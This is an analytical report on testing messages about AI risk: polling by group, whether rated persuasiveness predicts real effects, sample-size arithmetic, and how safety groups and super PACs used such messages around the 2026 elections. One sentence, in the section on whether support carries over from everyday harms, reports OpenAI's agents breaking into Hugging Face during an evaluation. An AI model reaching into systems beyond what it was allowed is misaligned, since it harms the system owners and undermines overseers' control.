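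Membership of a group can also change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) lists 162 independents among 1,330 people surveyed in February and March, while its other release for the same months lists 115 among the same total. The centre may have updated people's party affiliation between the two. Adding 47 people to a group of 115 could change its results considerably.

Researchers who compare many groups will also find some differences by chance. Six themes and 15 groups give 90 comparisons, and if no group differed from the rest, about four or five would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Several of the comparisons in the seven-country study were preregistered, but not the one between elite and other respondents.

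The ceiling problem also affects comparisons between groups, even in very large samples. If 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans already think AI is moving too fast, a message can raise agreement by at most 24 points among Democrats and 46 among Republicans. A larger effect on Republicans might therefore mean only that more of them were left to persuade.

### Which differences recur

The most frequent group difference is between women and men. Women were more worried in Seismic's five countries and more cautious in both Fox polls. But women and men did not clearly differ in their support for regulation in the seven-country study, and in Britain, if anything, men were slightly more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in all three 2026 polls that included the question, although the size of the gap varied greatly.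 Differences by age followed no consistent pattern.

All of these are differences in levels. The most promising difference in effects is between people who have already heard an argument and people who haven't. Newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates more than experts did, and information about job loss mainly affected American workers whose risk was higher than they had thought. The Harvard evidence is weak, so this conclusion is tentative. If it holds up, campaigners should look for people who haven't heard the argument, and polls that measure only worry won't identify them.

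## How well message tests predict persuasion in the world

Campaigners test messages to find out which will work best outside the survey. Research on other subjects suggests that asking people which messages are persuasive is a poor way to predict this. Controlled experiments are better, but only very large ones can distinguish messages whose effects are a few points apart. Even those usually measure how paid participants respond minutes after reading a message.

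### Do the highest-rated messages persuade the most?

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages. In each, researchers had measured how persuasive people thought the messages were and how much the messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message had the larger effect in 58% of comparisons, which O'Keefe could not distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A rough calculation from his figures gives a plausible range of 50% to 66%. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between a message's rank on ratings and its rank on effects was −0.05, or practically zero.

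Defenders of ratings point to a different correlation. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 earlier results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But that correlation compares people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. These invented scores out of 10 show the difference:

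| Reader | Message | Rating of the message | Support for a safety law afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | Jobs | 9 | 7 |
| Not worried | Jobs | 5 | 3 |
| Worried about AI | Extinction | 8 | 8 |
| Not worried | Extinction | 4 | 4 |

Readers who gave higher ratings generally supported the law more (correlation 0.88). But the jobs message had the higher average rating (7 against 6), while support was higher after the extinction message (6 against 5), so a campaigner who chose by ratings would choose the less persuasive message.

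Ratings may depend more on the reader than on the message. In several studies of anti-smoking adverts, smokers who already planned to quit rated the adverts as more effective than other smokers did. A campaign could therefore use high ratings to find receptive people, even if the ratings are little help in choosing a message.

This is a serious problem for the American choice test, in which jobs ranked first and extinction last. MaxDiff makes people compare messages directly, which may predict effects better than separate ratings do, but nobody appears to have checked a MaxDiff ranking of AI messages against their measured effects. The same problem affects dial readings and AI Impacts' ratings, in which a sham argument about music came third.

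Measured changes in opinion seem to be a much better guide to behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) drew on 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether it was measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A loss-of-control message that changes opinions more than a misuse message will therefore probably change behaviour more too.

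The message that does better in a test may still change behaviour very little. In one large test of climate messages on Americans, several strategies were persuasive, but none of the messages raised donations. Stated intentions can also mislead without a control group for comparison. In one case, people promised to sign one petition about AI and jobs about as often as another, but they signed it less often.

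### How much campaign ads differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best public evidence on how much messages differ. It is the study of 617 Democratic ads that Smith reported on before publication. Participants watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. On average, about 350 to 720 people saw each ad, depending on the type of election.

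| Elections | Average effect of an ad (points) | Standard deviation of the ads' true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last column estimates how much the ads' effects differed beyond chance. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.) The ads differed by only about a point, but that was about half the average effect, so a good ad could win perhaps 50% more votes than an average one for the same money.

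Hewitt and colleagues also had research assistants record each ad's tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts and other features. The features that predicted success in one set of elections usually did not predict it in the next. Together, the main features explained 0% to 39% of the variation in the ads' effects on voting, depending on the election. This is a reason to doubt any general rule drawn from a single season of AI tests, such as "start with children".

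All the ads were Democratic and about candidates, so the numbers may not apply to messages about AI laws. Four of the eight authors also have a financial interest in Swayable, which ran the tests. But the archive includes every candidate video test run on Swayable's platform in that period that met the study's criteria. The agreement also let the researchers publish whatever they found, so the campaigns could not hide ads that failed.

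### Can professionals pick the winner?

Message tests matter partly because experienced campaigners are poor at predicting which messages will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

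According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners were directly involved in developing messages. The researchers measured the messages' effects on 23,167 people, who gave 67,215 answers in total. That averages fewer than 400 answers per message, so the measured effects were noisy, and noise makes every forecaster look less accurate unless the analysis corrects for it. But the noise should affect practitioners and the public about equally, so it doesn't explain why the practitioners had so little advantage.

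Professionals did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though all groups expected larger effects than the messages had. A campaigner's intuition about AI messages may be useful, but the evidence gives little reason to trust it over a decent experiment.

### How many people a comparison needs

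To compare two messages on a yes-or-no question, researchers can estimate how many people they need per message with this formula:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who support the policy and d is the true difference between the messages. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If support is about 50% and the true difference is 3 points, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 people per message. Testing ten messages and a control group to that standard would take about 48,000 people. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed, because d is squared in the formula.

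The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. The figures in the table are calculated as if each test had used a yes-or-no question and groups of equal size.

| Test | People per group | Smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues, speeches on AI and jobs | 2,850 | 4 points |
| Center for the Governance of AI, articles on an arms race | 500 | 9 points |
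| Johanna, articles on catastrophe | 300 | 11 points |
| AI Impacts, arguments for existential risk | 45 | 30 points |
| Wilson, texts on AI risk | 25 | 40 points |

Only the first test comes close to detecting a 3-point difference. Several of these tests used rating scales, which can be somewhat more precise, but the smallest tests would still be too small to detect a difference of that size.

A small test can also exaggerate the differences it finds. With 300 people per group, an observed difference must be at least about 8 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 3 points, any significant result in the right direction will be more than two and a half times the true difference.

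Asking people's opinion before the message as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.7, about 2,200 people per message are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The evidence that asking beforehand doesn't distort the answers comes from only six experiments, all using convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers, as *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out.

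A test too small to settle which ad is best can still help a campaign that has to run one, because the ad with the highest score is more likely than the others to be the best. In simulations of US Senate races, Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns should spend roughly 10% to 13% of their media budgets on producing and testing ads. But the simulations assume that an ad's relative advantage in a survey carries over to the real world, which the researchers say nobody has tested. Advising other campaigners to avoid extinction messages requires much stronger evidence than choosing a campaign's next ad.

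### The best of many

The top-scoring message in a test of many messages usually looks more persuasive than it is. Suppose ten messages each raise support by exactly 2 points, and 1,000 people see each one. Chance will make some look stronger than others, and the top scorer will appear to raise support by about 4.4 points on average. This exaggeration grows as a pollster tests more messages.

Researchers can check a winning message's effect by testing it again on new people. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, researchers asked people to rate many messages about COVID-19 and then tested four of them in an experiment. All four increased people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message. About two weeks after one message had done well, the researchers tested it again under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. They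 suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, though opinions about the pandemic may also have hardened.

None of the four consistently did better than a standard public health message. AI tests could include a similar plain message, such as a short statement that AI carries risks and Congress is considering a law. Researchers could then see whether a carefully written warning does any more than mentioning the subject.

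### Pleasing, agreeing and not reading

Demand effects seem to be a smaller problem in online experiments than critics often assume. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five types of experiment with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reached a similar conclusion with 2,254 participants.

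These results are less reassuring about tests in which people know the person asking, such as Wilson's survey of his friends or the event at Harvard. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with this bias, and that when it isn't, researchers can estimate how large the bias could be. For example, they could tell one random group that they expect a warning to raise support for a law, and another that they expect it to lower support. If the warning's effect is about the same in both groups, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it.

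*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's less comforting explanation for the lack of demand effects, which is that participants may not be paying attention. People who haven't read the instructions can't adjust their answers to suit the researcher, but they probably haven't read the message either. If one in five participants answers without reading, a true effect of 5 points will look like 4.

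Researchers can remove inattentive people, but they should use a check that everyone takes before seeing a message, as Hewitt and colleagues did, rather than a quiz given only to the message groups. A good record on a survey platform is not enough. Sood reports evidence of poor-quality answers from workers who had completed at least 95% of their tasks.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Suppose a pollster randomly splits a sample in half. In one half, 70% agree that AI companies should need approval to release a new model. In the other, 45% agree that companies should be free to release one without approval. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must be willing to agree with both. Pollsters can detect this tendency by reversing the statement for half the sample, or avoid it by asking people to choose between two positions. The tendency matters more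 for polls than for controlled experiments, because the control group shares it and comparing the groups largely removes its effect.

### Effects that fade and attention that nobody gives

Most researchers testing messages about AI question people within minutes of the message, but effects can fade within days. Unlike most, Battiston checked again after two months and could no longer detect the speeches' effects. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in real campaigns and found that persuasion early in a campaign did not last until the election.

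Fading can also change which message is best. A frightening message might raise support by 5 points on the first day and 1 point a week later, while a duller one raises it by 3 points and then 2. A campaign with a vote in a month should prefer the second. Researchers would have to survey the same people again after a week or more to find the message that lasts, and recruit extra people at the start because many won't take the second survey.

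Survey participants also pay more attention than a real audience would. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that ads had effects about 100 times larger in their surveys than they would have in the field. For the 2020 races below the presidency, a 1.5-point effect in the survey corresponds to 0.015 points in the field, or 15 people in 100,000. The 100-fold difference accounts for effects fading over time and for differences in how people see the ads. It relies on an earlier estimate that television advertising costs $200 per vote.

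The gap between survey effects and campaign effects may well be smaller for AI, because party loyalty determines fewer people's views on it. But a 6-point effect in a survey doesn't mean that a campaign will move the public by 6 points. A campaign could measure how far the public moves by running ads in randomly chosen towns, then surveying people there and in other towns a few weeks later.

### Sponsors and what they publish

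A sponsor can mislead people without reporting any false numbers. If an advocacy group tests 20 messages that do nothing, on average one will show a statistically significant effect. The group can publish that result and leave out the other 19. It can also choose the wording, as both sides did in the polls on SB 1047, or put its most alarming result in the headline, as critics accused Blue Rose of doing.

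Safety groups deserve the same suspicion as industry groups. The AI Policy Institute and TechNet each published polls in which the public agreed with them. Testing companies have an interest too. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* cites the study by Broockman and colleagues as evidence that testing is crucial. The study does support that advice, but the advice also helps Grow Progress sell tests.

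Academics usually have no client, but their careers depend on publishing, and a surprising result is easier to publish than a null result. Some also campaign on the issue they study, as Soares does. Preregistration helps only if readers can find the results for every planned outcome. With public data, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, readers can check outcomes that an article's main text leaves out.

A trustworthy report of a message test discloses:

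- who paid for it, and what they want people to believe or do;
- the full messages and questions, in the order people saw them;
- how the researchers recruited people, and whom they removed;
- how many people saw each message, not just the total;
- the result for every message and outcome, with margins of error;
- what the researchers planned in advance, and how soon after the message they asked their questions.

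Few of the AI tests meet this standard. Engagious and Blue Rose, for example, don't say how many people took part in their tests of AI messages. Sharing a complete archive, as Swayable did, would be more useful than disclosing these details for each test, because readers could also see the tests that failed.

### What surveys miss about repetition and other people

Shenker-Osorio argues in *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* that survey tests measure the wrong kind of persuasion, because people form opinions mainly through their friends, family, identities and the phrases they hear repeatedly. A survey shows a message once to someone who is alone and paid to focus on it, so it can't test whether people would hear the message in ordinary life, repeat it or make it part of a national argument. She adds that many political tests use small samples to cut costs, and that they let in bots and habitual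 test-takers.

Shenker-Osorio, who advises progressive campaigns on messaging, uses experiments to improve how a campaign argues for its position, but not to decide what that position should be. She objects to Democrats finding out what already polls well and repeating it, which she calls "Pollingism". She thinks a campaign should instead try to shift public debate to the issues on which it can win.

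Other researchers share some of her concerns. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* notes that many people pay little attention to political messages and probably hear about policy from people they know. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a systematic review, says that existing studies can't estimate effects in real settings where messages compete. It also found that evidence that a policy doesn't work lowered support about as much as evidence that it works raised it. Opponents of an AI law might therefore reduce support for it by arguing that it wouldn't work.

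For AI, this criticism matters most for extinction warnings. Most people may find such a warning less compelling than one about jobs, but it might get more news coverage or start more conversations. The 2023 statement on extinction, for example, coincided with a peak in Google searches for "AI extinction". A choice test would not measure these effects. But people might also repeat the warning as a joke, so the criticism doesn't show that the warning works.

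Defenders of testing reply that experiments are still better than guesswork. Kalla told Yale that practitioners can use survey experiments instead of relying on their "gut feeling", and he and Broockman compare campaigns to medicine, where they say doctors randomly assign treatments to learn which ones work. This is a good argument against choosing between two versions of an ad by instinct, but it answers Shenker-Osorio less well, because a test can predict survey responses better than instinct does and still fail to predict what happens when people talk to each other.

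Her own approach needs evidence too. A campaign that repeated a bold message and won might have won anyway, and nobody can tell without a comparison. Researchers could test repetition by randomly assigning people to hear a message once or several times over a month. They could test social influence by sending the message to some people in randomly chosen towns and then surveying neighbours who didn't receive it.

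## How AI safety campaigns have used the results

Few AI safety groups have published a message test, chosen a message based on the results and then measured that message's effect. The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations ran a test and recommended starting with jobs and children. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI focus their campaigns on extinction, for reasons other than test results. Much of the disagreement is about which laws would prevent a catastrophe, which can't be settled by testing messages.

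### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to turn the support they win on jobs and children into rules broad enough to cover catastrophe. Their choice test probably confirmed a strategy that the Seismic Foundation already favoured. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had stressed three months earlier that people expected AI to make their lives worse "in deeply personal ways".

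In a summary for the Centre for Future Generations, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that their strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". In the full paper, they more cautiously say that success depends on what campaigners and policymakers do next. Neither organisation appears to have published results from a campaign that followed the advice, so it is unclear whether the advice has won any extra signatures, members or votes.

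The Future of Life Institute's advertising fits this advice. The National (2026) reported in February that the institute was funding an $8 million US campaign called Protect What's Human. One advert asks whether the next generation will grow up with human friends and teachers, and says that machines cannot raise children. The institute does not appear to have published a test of these adverts.

In an October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. These results could have led the institute to choose a different message for its adverts. But the survey asked about expert-level and superhuman AI, while the adverts support state laws on safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. The best message may depend on which law a campaign wants, so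 the survey doesn't show that the adverts were a mistake.

### Keeping extinction central

MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley whose president is Nate Soares, chose its blunt tone deliberately. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss or stop inviting it in the short term, and expected a reputation for straight talk to matter more. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for not leading with job loss or bioterrorism:

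- Listeners notice when a speaker's stated worry isn't the real one, and stop trusting them.
- Officials respond better to honest talk about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) than to substitutes such as deepfakes.
- Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people from familiar issues to this one.

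A message test could examine the claims about trust and about how officials respond, but not the other two. Soares's evidence on officials comes mainly from private conversations and from his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recounts that they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is an impressive response to a book with such a title, but there is no comparison with how the same people would have responded to a book about, for example, AI and jobs. Soares also says that most elected officials declined to comment.

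The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares appears to be the only published message test connected with MIRI. It took place after the book came out and tested a single message, so it can't have guided the decision to lead with extinction.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, presents the extinction argument directly to legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting British parliamentarians of all parties between late 2024 and May 2025. According to Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, and more than 110 UK lawmakers joined its coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that eleven MPs later co-sponsored an amendment on catastrophic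 AI risk and that ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers and journalists over 10,000 emails.

These signatures are real actions by people with power, which hardly any message test has measured. They make it difficult to argue that extinction warnings generally put politicians off. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than their colleagues, and a briefing on AI-designed weapons might have recruited just as many. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing which argument opens each briefing and comparing how many politicians sign.

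PauseAI, which organises protests for a pause in AI development, has been less consistent. A January 2025 copy of its *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to defer to experts and show people expert surveys, the kind of argument that came last in the AI Impacts survey. By June 2026, PauseAI's page *AI is not just coming for your job* began with job loss, then discussed AI decisions about loans and medical diagnoses, and then extinction. This order resembles the layered script that Engagious recommended, but PauseAI published the page before Engagious ran the tests.

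PauseAI had also tried recruiting people through other concerns about AI. Someone who worked there recalls that the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 opponents of AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. Media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. This experience is slight evidence against the idea that any concrete harm will attract supporters, but we can infer little from it about appeals based on jobs or children.

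### Polls as evidence for legislators

Campaigners also use surveys to persuade legislators that a policy is popular. Such a survey needs a good sample and a question that an opponent would accept as fair, but it doesn't need to compare messages. The Future of Life Institute presented its October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults this way, calling the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* cites large majorities for regulation in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where the institute was buying adverts.

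Volunteers use the same kind of figures. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for people meeting US legislators, suggests mentioning that 97% of Americans agree AI needs rules. That figure doesn't show which rules people want or whether the issue would affect their vote. The guide also suggests trying new arguments on congressional staff, but warns against overcorrecting after a few reactions.

None of these groups appears to have measured whether seeing a poll changes a legislator's vote. Researchers could test this by sending randomly chosen state legislators the poll results for their own districts before a vote, then comparing their votes with those of their colleagues.

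### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the money on AI. Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state laws. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. The Intercept, a news site, analysed official spending records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries (summarised in HR NEWS, 2026). By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million.

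Reports differ on how much Anthropic has given Public First. Earlier reports put the total at $20 million, while The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* puts it at $40 million by September, perhaps because the company gave again. The Intercept reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit that received its money from spending it on elections, so the full amount shouldn't count as campaign advertising.

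The industry's side did not always mention AI directly in its adverts. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, that instead called him a "Trump conservative" and promoted investing in American technology to beat China. The super PAC, Leading the Future, may have judged that Republican primary voters like the race against China more than they like AI, but it has published no test showing this.

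Conservative groups that favour limits on AI have emphasised families. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) announced a coalition of parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders. The coalition launched with a video of parents whose children were harmed by chatbots and a poll that it said showed "overwhelming political risk for siding with Big Tech". In Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. Appeals to family and appeals to beat China compete for the same Republican voters, but no published experiment seems to have compared them.

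On the Democratic side, Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. In November 2026, after the election, it announced an initial $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI (Associated Press, 2026). Its chief programme officer, Maddie Kriger, said getting this right would be "critical to winning people's votes" and that the group wanted to be ready for worse AI incidents. If Tomorrow Together added a few policy questions to each test, it could also find out which messages build support for safety rules.

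### Why a win doesn't show that a message worked

Alex Bores's race for Congress shows how hard it is to learn from an election result. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. In November 2025, Weigel thought the industry's attack had helped Bores by making him better known. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, 35% to 39% with most votes counted.

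Bores's loss does not show whether the adverts helped him, hurt him or did nothing, though Leading the Future could call it a victory. New York's governor had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Without the fight over AI, Bores might have lost by ten points or won.

A group's record across many races can be even more misleading, because the group can choose to back candidates who would probably win without its help. Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed sitting members of Congress such as Ritchie Torres and Yvette Clarke, and incumbents usually win their primaries. In the general election, only 31% of Leading the Future's spending went to competitive races.

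It is also unclear whether campaigning on AI limits helped Democrats win. Weigel reports that they won wherever they did so in the November 2025 elections, but Democrats did well generally that month. The party's sweeping wins a year later would have included many candidates whose AI message made no difference, and exit polls can't show which ones.

### Does support won on everyday harms carry over to catastrophe?

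Trippenbach and colleagues hope that if a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide and parents demanded a law, Congress would respond with safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. The agency in charge would gain staff and legal powers, which it could later use to regulate AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one agenda.

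Congress could also respond only with age limits for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that symbolic laws could calm the public without giving the government any new capacity. Even a demanding child-safety law might miss the most dangerous systems. For example, a rule about testing chatbots before children use them would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during an evaluation.

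*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, contributed to a law that gives online platforms broad duties, which ministers and regulators can extend. This is good evidence that one tragedy can lead to wide-ranging rules, but these rules concern harm from online services, and none limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. The paper calls the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI its least proven claim.

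A British trial supports starting with concrete harms, but not necessarily with jobs. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction did worst, but remedies for environmental harms probably help least against catastrophe. For example, a town can solve its water problem by making a company build its data center elsewhere.

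Other evidence that extinction campaigns have failed is weaker. The post contrasts about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest with over 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data center in Pennsylvania, but signing a petition is much easier than joining a march. It also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's survey, among others, as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions, but a campaign shouldn't rely on the reported drop until someone explains the difference.

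The failure of SB 1047 in California didn't settle the dispute either. One of its drafters thought a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too timid, because politicians who heard about annual safety reports took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He concedes that the evidence fitted both views.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians and objects only to using extinction to mobilise the public. Soares accepts that pointing out how different issues overlap could build support, and objects mainly to people hiding what they believe. A campaigner who starts with jobs and then says plainly that AI could kill everyone would meet most of both sides' demands. It is still unclear whether people who join because they worry about jobs will later support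 limits on superintelligence.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether passing one AI law changes public support for further limits. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that Congress had just passed a law protecting children from chatbots, then ask everyone about limits on building more powerful AI. Lower support in that half would suggest that an early success satisfies people, and higher support would suggest that it encourages them to ask for more. The researchers would need to tell participants afterwards that the law was made up.

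The next Congress will be a less controlled test. Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senate Democrats, who take the majority in January, may start with data centers, safety standards, and more monitoring and research. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had opposed AI regulation, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Support seems to be carrying over from everyday harms, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that warnings of extinction had also reached the mainstream by September, after Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. If Congress passes strong safety standards, campaigners who stress everyday harms and those who stress extinction will both be able to claim credit.
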